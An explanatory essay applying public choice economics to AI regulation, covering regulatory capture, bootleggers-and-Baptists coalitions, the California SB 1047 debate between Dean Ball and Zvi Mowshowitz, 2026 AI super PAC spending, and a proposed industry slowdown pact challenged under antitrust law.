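# Public choice critiques of AI regulation: capture, incentives and government failure

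## What public choice economics says about regulators

Public choice is the economic study of political decisions. Economists in the field assume that officials, voters and lobbyists respond to incentives as people in markets do, and they study what kinds of laws result. The field took shape in the United States in the 1950s and 1960s, and George Mason University in Virginia has long been a center for it. In the 2020s, writers at George Mason's Mercatus Center, the Cato Institute (a libertarian think tank in Washington) and similar organizations applied it to proposals to regulate artificial intelligence. They argue that AI companies will end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them, that a regulator will try to expand its own authority, and that its staff will know too little to write good rules.

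The usual case for regulation starts from market failure, a situation in which voluntary buying and selling leaves people worse off than they could be. A common cause is an externality, a cost that falls on somebody outside the deal. Suppose a company sells access to an AI model, a customer uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital closes for a week. The hospital and its patients bear the loss, though they had no part in the sale. A $10 million safeguard that would spare outsiders $50 million in expected damage is worth buying, but a company that pays for only a small fraction of the damage has little financial reason to buy it. A rule could require the company to buy it anyway.

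Public choice economists ask whether an actual rule would do so. Government failure occurs when public intervention leaves people worse off than a feasible alternative would, including doing nothing. In a 2026 introduction to public choice for Econlib, Michael Munger traces the field to impatience with economists who found a market failure and then assumed that a kindly and competent government would fix it.

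### The same people in both places

The method comes from Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They begin with individuals, because only individuals make choices, and "the government" is a name for many people choosing under a set of rules. Their chapter *Politics and the Economic Nexus* challenges the assumption, which they thought political theorists had never examined, that a person who pursues private gain in the market has different motives in public life. In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, James Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan later argued that anyone who assumes different motives in the two settings bears the burden of proof.

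This is a milder claim than "politicians are selfish", since the person in Buchanan and Tullock's models may be an egoist, an altruist or some mixture. They also thought of politics as a form of exchange from which everyone can gain. For example, Robinson Crusoe and Friday both want a fortress, and one fortress protects them both, so they build it together. But the theory rules out assuming that executives are greedy and inspectors are saintly. If an inspector behaves differently from an executive, one should look for the reason in the rules each works under. For instance, an executive loses customers when a product fails, while an agency may well get a bigger budget when its rule fails.

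Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged that assuming people want different things does not, by itself, predict what governments will do. To get predictions, they added the assumption that people in politics will, on average, choose a better measurable economic position over a worse one. They defended this second assumption on the ground that its predictions might fit the facts, and they expected it to explain only an unknown fraction of political life. The claim that AI regulators will serve the AI industry is therefore a forecast to check against evidence, since it does not follow from the method alone.

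### Why four firms can outlobby 100 million people

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, showed that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even when they are all rational and agree on the goal. Most social scientists had assumed that they would. A tariff or a lower price benefits every member of the group, including those who did nothing to win it, so in a large group each member does best by leaving the work to others. In a small group, one member's share of the benefit may be big enough to justify paying for the whole campaign.

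In a hypothetical example, a rule on AI products costs 100 million consumers $2 each and gives four established firms $30 million each, perhaps by keeping out smaller rivals. Consumers lose $200 million and the firms gain $120 million, for a net loss of $80 million. Yet an hour spent reading the bill is worth more to a consumer than $2, and one letter to a legislator will almost certainly change nothing. If every consumer gave $1 to a campaign that defeated the rule, each would come out a dollar ahead, but each would do better still by keeping the dollar and letting the others pay. Any one of the firms, meanwhile, could fund a successful $5 million lobbying effort alone and still gain $25 million. Economists call this rent-seeking, which means spending resources to gain income through political favor rather than by producing something of value. The lobbying adds to the $80 million loss because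 the lawyers and lobbyists could have spent their time on something useful.

The same problem can also block a good rule. Suppose a safety rule costs the four firms $30 million each and spares 100 million people an expected loss of $2 each. The rule creates $80 million of net value, but the firms have a strong financial reason to oppose it and hardly anyone has a financial reason to fight for it. The organized side has the advantage in both cases, so whether the result is too much regulation or too little depends on what that side wants. Consumers fail to organize against a bad rule for the same reason that markets fail to supply clean air. Olson called his theory "really a general statement of the logic of market failure" in his entry *Collective Action* in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (2008 edition).

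Olson also limited his argument in ways that people who borrow it tend to leave out. He thought single industries had outsized power over matters of special importance to them, such as a tax loophole, but that business as a whole did not. On questions that divide a nation, an industry faces unions and other large organized groups, and he noted that some observers regarded support from the National Association of Manufacturers as a "kiss of death" for a bill. He added that his theory was not much use for studying philanthropic and religious organizations. This matters for AI safety laws because much of the pressure for them comes from nonprofits that depend on donations.

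### Stigler's theory of who gets regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, built a theory of regulation on similar premises. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but it has become the usual name for the idea. It means the shaping of rules or their enforcement to serve a special interest, usually the regulated industry, at the public's expense.

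In this account, only the state has the power to coerce, and political parties supply that power in return for votes and resources. An industry could ask for a cash subsidy, but that would attract new firms to share it. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, and he pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938. An industry may also ask for official price-fixing or for measures that hold back substitutes for its product. Legislators grant these favors because industries they refuse will strongly oppose them, while the voters who benefit from a refusal barely notice. Bruce Yandle later added that such an industry often finds allies who want the same rule on moral grounds, a pairing he named "bootleggers and Baptists".

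Stigler tested the idea on state limits on the size and weight of trucks. Every American state had such limits by the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Stigler predicted looser limits where farms had many trucks, where rail hauls were long (trucks competed poorly over distance) and where roads were good. For four-wheel trucks, all three factors had the effect he predicted and together accounted for about half the variation between 48 states. For six-wheel trucks, they accounted for about a quarter. He also tried to explain the timing of state licensing for eleven occupations, but more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the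 results "are not robust".

That is weak support for the phrase "as a rule". An anniversary essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, a Chicago colleague, kept the insight but softened the rule. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that he allows that a regulation can do good on balance and still hurt competition. Requiring proof that a new drug is safe and effective protects patients, but a large company can bear the cost more easily than a small one. Peltzman's version is probably more useful for AI, because it recognizes that a safety rule can be worthwhile and still favor large companies.

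Stigler's article found that small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market, contrary to the common claim that regulation simply hands a market to its biggest companies. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8 percent. However, Stigler had industries with many firms in mind, and only a handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

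### What a regulator cannot know

Friedrich Hayek's argument applies even to an honest official whom no one lobbies. Such an official would still face the knowledge problem: the facts needed for good decisions are scattered among many people, and no single authority can gather them. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives examples such as a half-used machine or a ship about to sail with an empty hold. Statistics lose this kind of detail because whoever compiles them has to lump unlike things together. Prices convey it better, because if a tin mine fails, tin becomes more expensive and thousands of users economize without knowing or caring why.

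Hayek was writing about central planning, where one authority directs a whole economy, and applying his argument to a regulator that inspects a few companies takes an extra step. He allowed that well-chosen experts might be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, though he added that somebody must still choose the experts. How far his argument applies therefore depends on what an AI regulator has to find out. Whether a model can write working attack code is close to a scientific question, but deciding whether and how a hospital, a law firm and a farm should each use that model takes knowledge of time and place, and there his case is strong. Prices also reflect externalities poorly. For example, the price of an AI subscription contains very little information about the patients of a hospital that another subscriber might attack.

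### Comparing real institutions with real ones

A flawed market or a flawed regulator can look hopeless when examined alone. The economist Harold Demsetz argued in a 1969 article, which the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes at length, that studying only the market cannot show whether government would do better. He was responding to Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free enterprise would invest too little in invention and concluded that government or some other nonprofit body should pay for research. The Fraser Institute likens Arrow to a skating judge who watches the first contestant and then awards the prize to the second, unseen.

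Demsetz named three errors that follow from comparing reality with an ideal. The "grass is always greener" error is to assume that an untried alternative works. The "free lunch" error is to call an arrangement inefficient while ignoring what it would cost to improve it. For example, leaving iron ore in the ground is not inefficient if digging it out costs more than the ore is worth. The "people could be different" error is to propose a reform that works only if people are less cautious or less inclined to shirk than they are.

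Economists have mostly used the argument against advocates of government action, but it applies equally to their opponents. Showing that AI companies underspend on security does not establish that a regulator would improve matters. A critic who shows that the regulator would be slow, ill-informed and open to lobbying still has to show that the hospital in the earlier example is better off without one. That requires saying what lawsuits, insurers and the companies' concern for their reputations would do about the attack, taking into account the defects of each. Munger likewise argues that public choice gives no license to assume that politics is "always wicked and markets always virtuous".

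### The writers who apply the theory to AI

The legal scholar Dickinson uses most of these arguments in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He cites Stigler and Olson for the view that large technology companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them, and Hayek for the view that legislators cannot gather the knowledge they would need. He names a real alternative, as Demsetz would require, in the general law of fraud, contract and injury, which judges adapt case by case. Dickinson also draws on *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) by Adam Thierer, who opposes basing policy on worst-case fears. Thierer spent years at the Mercatus Center before moving to the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute has argued for light regulation of AI.

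Tyler Cowen, the George Mason economist who has long led Mercatus, connects the AI debate to the older literature. He co-edited *Market Failure or Success* (2002), a collection that reprints Demsetz's article, according to Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2016).

Dean Ball has had the most direct role in policy of anyone in this circle. He worked at the Manhattan Institute and the Hoover Institution before becoming a research fellow at Mercatus, according to the Mercatus Center's *Dean W. Ball* page. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) thanks both Cowen and Thierer. He wrote there that free societies have a legitimate interest in limiting catastrophic misuse of new technologies, though he preferred competing private overseers to a central government regulator. Later in 2025 he was a senior policy adviser at the White House Office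 of Science and Technology Policy, where he co-wrote the administration's AI Action Plan. He then returned to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank where he had already held a part-time post. On July 6, 2026 he started at OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures while staying on at the foundation as a non-resident fellow, as Graves and Bodach (2026) announced in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*. The job covers the company's policy on frontier AI and its internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*. If the same motives operate everywhere, they also influence policy writers, so it matters that Ball wrote his 2025 framework before he worked for a company that frontier rules would bind.

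Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, is a useful critic of this group because he agrees with much of what its members say about other industries. He founded Balsa Research, a small nonprofit that campaigns against the Jones Act, a 1920 law that reserves shipping between American ports for American-built vessels. The law is close to a textbook case of Olson's logic, because it benefits a few shipyards and raises costs for every buyer of shipped goods. Mowshowitz nonetheless supported SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models that the governor vetoed in September 2024. He accepts that regulators do damage, but he disagrees with the group about the risks of not regulating. He thinks an unregulated race to build more capable models could end in human extinction, an error that could not be corrected.

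## Capture by the industry being regulated

People who warn that AI companies will capture their regulators can mean opposite things. Free-market critics mostly fear that the largest developers will get strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Many academic critics of the industry fear that the same developers will get weak rules or none, leaving the public exposed. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on the research literature to define capture as policy that works against the public interest and results from industry influence. Either outcome can fit this definition, which excludes bad rules that no company sought and good rules that companies lobbied for.

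The remedies for capture can conflict, since critics worried about strict rules will want generous exemptions for small firms, while those worried about weak rules may see such exemptions as what lobbyists wanted. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, took a stake in the new AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed cited him as an example of industry influence. But Mistral was a small challenger to much bigger American companies, so a free-market critic could defend the same exemption as good for competition.

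### How strict rules can protect large firms

The case for the strict-rules version starts with fixed costs. A rule might require every AI developer to run safety tests, file reports and pay an outside auditor, at a cost of $5 million a year regardless of size. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a firm with $10 billion in sales and 25 percent for a firm with $20 million. If the small firm closes and half its customers move to the large one, the large firm gains $10 million in revenue. If it keeps 60 percent of that as profit, it earns $6 million from a rule that cost it $5 million, so a firm can benefit from a rule it complained about in public.

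Officials also have to decide which tests to require, and many of the people who know enough to advise them work for the developers. Dickinson argues that rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources make capture more likely in AI than in conventional industries, because officials need technical fluency even to ask useful questions. A company can benefit from this without lying if it presents what it already does as good practice. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify their existing practices, because they would avoid new spending while their competitors had to catch up.

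The revolving door, meaning the movement of staff between government and industry, could make AI regulation more lenient or more complicated. Officials who hope to work for an AI company later have a reason to go easy on it. They may also have a reason to write complicated rules, because companies that must follow such rules value people who understand them. One think-tank expert told Wei and colleagues that industry would eagerly recruit whoever wrote the first AI rules. Others in the study doubted that the revolving door mattered much yet, at a time when governments had few AI rules to administer.

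### Yandle's theory applied to AI safety

Yandle took the name "bootleggers and Baptists" from bans on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists support the bans because they object to the sales, and bootleggers support them because they remove legal competition for a day. The two groups can support the same law without working together.

Yandle, an adjunct professor at the Mercatus Center, applied the theory to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. His main example was the Senate testimony of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2023. Altman warned of the dangers of powerful AI and recommended an agency that would license AI systems and could revoke the licenses. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed licensing soon afterwards. Yandle accepted that Altman's motives might be altruistic, but noted that OpenAI would help to set the standards for everyone who came later. He was especially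 wary of regulation through continual meetings between companies, officials and advocacy groups. He thought competitors would learn what the others were developing and have less reason to try something radically new.

The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. It accepts that many of them are sincere, so its argument does not depend on bad faith. It argues that AI companies would want to be bootleggers because competition is hurting them. By its account, the lead at the frontier has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. Companies in that position may look to the state for protection.

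This is a plausible motive, but R Street does not name an AI rule that a leading developer won at its rivals' expense. A bootlegger's support is also weak evidence of whether a rule is good. The 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals was worth having, even though DuPont backed it and was well placed to sell the substitutes. Opponents of regulation can form the same kind of coalition. Investors who profit when AI companies avoid safety costs have allies who oppose the rules on principle, including some of the think tanks that use Yandle's theory.

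### Exempting small firms

A legislature can avoid much of the fixed-cost problem by exempting small firms. SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The hypothetical $5 million compliance cost would be at most 5 percent of that, and only half a percent of a billion-dollar training run. A startup that could raise a billion dollars for computing could presumably afford it. An economist at a think tank told Wei and colleagues that concerns about regulatory barriers to entry did not apply at that scale.

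Ball replies that the frontier keeps moving, so a fixed threshold that covers only the leaders today will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Suppose the law covers any model trained with at least as much computing power as $100 million buys now, and the price of computing halves every two years. The same amount of computing will cost $25 million in four years and about $6 million in eight, when the $5 million compliance bill would nearly double the cost of the cheapest model covered.

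A dollar threshold avoids that problem, though it will still cover more firms as training budgets grow. Lawmakers could also let an agency raise the threshold over time, but that would give companies something new to lobby about, and people would disagree about whether the lobbying was capture. A researcher at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that industry's push for higher computing thresholds in the AI Act was an attempt to weaken the law. Ball would probably see a higher threshold as relief for firms that the law should never have covered.

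### Studies of industry influence

In an early study, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One of the two reasoned that developers had not yet built successful businesses to protect, which is a much weaker argument in late 2026.

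Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They were more concerned about how companies shaped the discussion. Agenda-setting, such as persuading officials that regulation would give China the lead, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. These are informed opinions from a small sample of policy experts outside the industry, recruited partly through referrals. They show what the experts worried about but do not establish what companies achieved.

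In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (June 2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to count instances of capture in news reports. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, revolving doors and retaliation against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. They also identified 11 recurring arguments alongside these mechanisms, the most common being that regulation stifles innovation. None was an argument for stricter binding rules, which also suggests that the industry wants weak rules.

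But the total of 249 is easy to misread as a measure of how common capture is. The researchers took 25 of the 100 articles from a set they had collected because it dealt with capture, and 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second. Two people labeled each article independently, and before discussing their labels they agreed exactly on 21 articles and had no label in common on 35. The list is also very broad, and includes breaking existing laws, hyping technology and "playing victim", none of which requires any influence over a regulator. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not measure how much capture occurs or how it affects regulation, and their results are more useful as a catalog of tactics.

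Public comments are one possible channel for capture. American agencies usually have to invite them before issuing a rule, and a company might use its comment to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can check. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract their cited sources. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses.

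Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. That conclusion seems right but limited. A developer's main advantage is its knowledge of its own unreleased models, for which it has no published source to cite. The study also did not examine whether agencies followed the advice, and companies can reach officials through private meetings, lobbyists and congressional testimony.

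### SB 1047 and the 2026 midterms

Most large AI developers lobbied against California's SB 1047, though they would be expected to support such a bill if they wanted strict rules to protect them from competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic first asked for changes that narrowed the bill, and after the legislature made many of them, it told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was a newer competitor, said that California should probably pass it.

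OpenAI's record is particularly hard to square with the moat theory. Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, but in Europe the company lobbied to keep its GPT models out of the AI Act's "high risk" category, and in 2024 it opposed a California bill that required no license, arguing that Congress should set such rules, not a state. A defender of the theory could plausibly answer that a company may favor a moat and still dislike a bill that exposes it to lawsuits, or that OpenAI wanted a federal rule it could influence more easily. But if support for regulation and opposition to it both count as evidence of moat-seeking, the theory no longer predicts anything.

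Ball, who shares many of the free-market critics' concerns, concedes that the technology industry "has been remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. He says big technology firms have more often used existing rules to their advantage. He worries more about other groups that might lobby an AI regulator, such as the professions whose work AI threatens.

The 2026 midterm elections provide a larger test, because companies and investors gave tens of millions of dollars to promote the policies they preferred. There were two main networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a national law overriding state ones. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz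 gave it $25 million each and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. Public First wanted stronger safeguards, and its nonprofit arm received $40 million from Anthropic, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, say the spending reflected political divisions within the industry.

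Estimates of the total differ. Stan cites a tracker's figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage uses another tracker's figure of $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from groups that favor light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want more safeguards or a less powerful industry.

Money from Andreessen Horowitz's founders and OpenAI's president thus went towards preventing strict rules, which fits the academic critics' account better than the free-market one. Anthropic is the best candidate for a bootlegger, since it is a leading developer that pays for a campaign to regulate leading developers. Its donations are equally consistent with a sincere belief that the technology is dangerous, so the details of the rules it supports would be better evidence. A company seeking protection from competition would want rules that impose costs on smaller rivals, while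 one worried about catastrophe should be content to exempt those rivals until their models become dangerous.

Neither network got everything it wanted from its spending. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, by Gage's count, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. The Democrats backed by Public First won, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. Democrats did exceptionally well that year, so it is hard to tell how much any of this spending affected the results.

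Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. He still expected members of Congress to fear the industry's campaign groups less, and AI companies to soften their opposition to regulation. Voters had sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Stigler's account of capture relies on voters barely noticing what an industry gets. By late 2026, AI companies could no longer count on that, at least on data centers.

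### Self-restraint or cartel

AI companies can also restrict themselves without a regulator. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down so that safety work could keep up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed class. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported for the Associated Press that the plaintiffs consider this an illegal agreement among competitors that gives customers less for their money. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the US government to mediate or at least enable talks between the companies.

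A safety pact between AI companies is structured much like a cartel. Each company might be willing to slow down if the others did, but would lose customers if it slowed down alone. The plaintiffs themselves cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Sellers who want to raise prices face the same problem and solve it the same way, by agreeing on a limit and watching each other for cheating. But a price cartel benefits sellers at their customers' expense, while a slowdown could protect people who are not customers, if the danger is real.

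The plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American antitrust law generally protects companies that lobby together, even for a rule that would hurt their competitors. From a public choice perspective, this distinction is odd because a private agreement tends to collapse once a member sees a profit in breaking it, while a government can force everyone to comply, including firms that never agreed. Stigler would have expected regulation to produce the more durable cartel. The fragility of a private agreement also makes it a weaker protection against catastrophe.

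On November 30, Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in ability (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Brockman signed this proposal less than a month after the election in which his money had supported the campaign for light regulation. He may have changed his mind, or he may prefer that AI companies write the limits rather than Congress.

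Unlike an ordinary barrier to entry, such a cap would hold back the leaders and let others catch up. Its effect on competition would depend on how companies prove that their safeguards work. If the proof is very expensive, or if established companies judge whether a newcomer has supplied it, the fixed-cost problem returns.

The companies would also need a measure of capability that they could all check. A week earlier, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. But developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks, and this can make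 a model much more capable without improving its text prediction. Ball pointed out in 2025 that many thresholds for regulating AI models would not have covered the reasoning models trained this way, which were plainly at the frontier. A limit on perplexity could have the same gap, and companies could stay within it while their models became more dangerous.

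## How a regulator's incentives and limited knowledge could distort the rules

A regulator that AI companies could not influence might still write bad rules. Its staff would have budgets and reputations to protect and might not know enough to tell a dangerous model from a useful one. In 2024, Ball made this argument in detail about the Frontier Model Division, a California agency that SB 1047 would have created.

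### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) on February 7, 2024, and legislators amended it several times before the governor vetoed it. The original text would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to models likely to perform about as well. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to determine whether the developer could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that it would have a hazardous capability. A capability was hazardous if it made it much easier to cause a disaster such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

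A developer that could rule out this possibility would certify that to the state. Any other developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety plan. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

The Frontier Model Division would have been a new office in the state's Department of Technology. Its staff would have reviewed developers' annual reports, issued safety standards, accredited private inspectors and advised the attorney general on possible violations. They would have had no power to approve models or sue anyone. Legislators removed the division from the bill in August 2024, according to Tech Policy Press, so Ball's argument is about an agency that was never created.

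### What Ball and Mowshowitz disagreed about

Ball attacked the bill the week it was introduced. His *California's Effort to Strangle AI* warned that it would "effectively outlaw" new open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. After Cowen linked to the post, Mowshowitz replied with *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, which went through the bill section by section. He thought the bill would do some good but worried about loopholes and weak penalties. Ball answered in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*.

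Mowshowitz and Ball disagreed first about which models the bill covered. Mowshowitz said that at most three existing models qualified (GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude) and that no existing open model did. Ball was more concerned about the future, because open models had already caught up with GPT-3.5 and he expected them to catch up with GPT-4.

The bill's text supports Ball's claim about later years, because the performance test had no minimum cost and so could have covered a startup that built a strong model cheaply. It is less clear whether the required performance would have risen as the best models improved. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treated it as fixed at the 2024 level, in which case the bill would have covered more firms every year.

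Mowshowitz was right that the main duties did not apply to models derived from existing ones, which include most open models. But he exaggerated when he wrote that any model behind the frontier could automatically count as safe. A model qualified if it scored lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already certified as safe, or than a model outside the rules that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. If nobody could certify the leading model, developers of weaker models could not qualify by scoring below it.

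Ball was right that developers had duties "before initiating training". One was to refrain from training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Mowshowitz wrote that he saw no rule imposing precautions at that stage and that nobody was saying a developer could not train. He had summarized most of the duties himself but left that one out. He was right, though, that a developer unable to certify its model in advance could still train it if it took the precautions and no unreasonable risk remained.

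Mowshowitz and Ball each got something wrong about perjury. The bill required developers to certify a model's safety under penalty of perjury, which Mowshowitz's post did not mention. Ball claimed that any developer whose certification proved incorrect would risk four years in prison. But perjury usually requires a knowingly false statement, as he acknowledged in his rebuttal, so an honest mistake should not have been enough. Under a separate provision, a developer that made an unreasonable certification still owed the duties it had hoped to avoid. By April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) listed a new protection for developers who made a good-faith error, reported it and stopped operating the model until they complied. In August, legislators replaced the criminal penalties with civil ones.

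These points reflected a disagreement about how to read a law. Mowshowitz thought critics were wrong to assume that officials would enforce every word, because if they enforced all laws that way, everyone would be in jail within a week. Ball replied that officials do enforce many laws as written, including those on building nuclear plants. For cases where officials use discretion, he asked who would exercise it and under what political pressure.

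The bill's text shows how much choice officials had, though not how they would have behaved. The original bill said the attorney general "shall" sue on reasonable cause to believe someone was violating it, which favors Ball's literal reading. By July, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) said "may" instead.

### How an agency might expand its job

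Ball's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (2024) moved from the bill's text to the incentives of the people who would apply it. Ball explicitly assumed that within 10 to 20 years, and perhaps sooner, AI will threaten the incomes of politically powerful groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers. He also assumed that these groups can put pressure on regulators, directly or through politicians. Both assumptions seem reasonable.

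His story also assumes that the expected catastrophes do not happen, which leaves the division's staff with little to do. Ball expects them to look for a way to prove their worth. Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, or move them to private schools that AI has made cheaper. Public schools lose students, and the teachers' unions demand action. The AI tutors probably run on the same frontier models that the division oversees, because general models tend to overtake specialized ones.

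Legislators and unions then ask the division whether the tutors are biased or follow the state curriculum. The staff have no authority over such questions, but they have expertise and a budget to defend, so they reexamine the developer's safety paperwork and decide that its assurances were not reasonable after all. A subpoena or lawsuit follows, and grateful legislators give the division more staff and wider powers.

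The later steps in Ball's scenario are further assumptions, though he presents them as consequences of his earlier ones. Officials with little to do might stay idle. Legislators might not reward them, and a court might throw out the lawsuit, since a tutor that ignores the curriculum is nothing like a mass-casualty weapon. If there are five uncertain steps, and each has a 70 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones do, the whole sequence has only a 17 percent chance. Ball could fairly answer that teachers are one group among many. If five professions each had an independent 17 percent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 60 percent. The true figure would be lower because their chances are linked, since a busy agency or a strict court would frustrate all five.

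The bill gave the division standards to write and inspectors to accredit, which also weakens Ball's description of an idle agency filing certificates. His point about fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, was stronger. The July version let the division decide, from 2027, how much computing power would bring a fine-tuned version of a covered model under the law, with no minimum cost. Ball thought the division could set a different threshold for each industry. That would not have made poor algebra teaching count as a catastrophe, but it could have imposed safety paperwork on companies that make AI tutors.

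Ball's 2025 framework extends the argument to any central AI regulator, which he thinks would become a "legal chokepoint" where every threatened profession could lobby. A profession might ask for a rule requiring one of its licensed members to review any AI output that competes with their work. But Ball's example of this is a bill in the Nevada Senate, so professions can evidently seek such protection without an AI agency. He would rather have legislatures settle these disputes openly, but Olson's logic applies to legislatures too, since the professions are organized and most of their customers are not.

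A reader who commented on Ball's 2024 essay shared his concerns but was more afraid of having no agency at all. If a scandal broke, perhaps because somebody got a chatbot to produce racist material, an existing agency might bend its rules a little to look busy. The reader expected that without an agency, politicians would write a new law during a moral panic, and that it would be broader and worse. This scenario is as speculative as Ball's. It assumes that politicians under pressure will be content with the agency they have rather than expand it.

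### Blame for harm and blame for delay

Officials also get more blame for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a harmless one. If they approve a model and a criminal uses it to shut down a power grid, reporters will find out who approved it. Patients may wait longer for a drug if officials hold back for a year a harmless model that would have helped discover it, but they will probably never know that the delay affected them. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to be too cautious. Critics of drug regulation have long made the same argument.

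An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a new model will turn out to be either harmful or beneficial, and the harm would be as large as the benefit. Approval is then worthwhile whenever the chance of harm, *p*, is below 50 percent. But suppose officials expect ten times as much blame for approving a harmful model as for blocking a beneficial one. Their expected blame is 10*p* if they approve the model and 1 − *p* if they block it. They approve only if 10*p* is less than 1 − *p*, so *p* must be below 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. If the ratio is 100 to 1, *p* must be below 1/101, or just under 1 percent. Officials would therefore approve a model with a 5 percent chance of harm at a ratio of 10 to 1 but block it at 100 to 1, though approval would be worthwhile in both cases.

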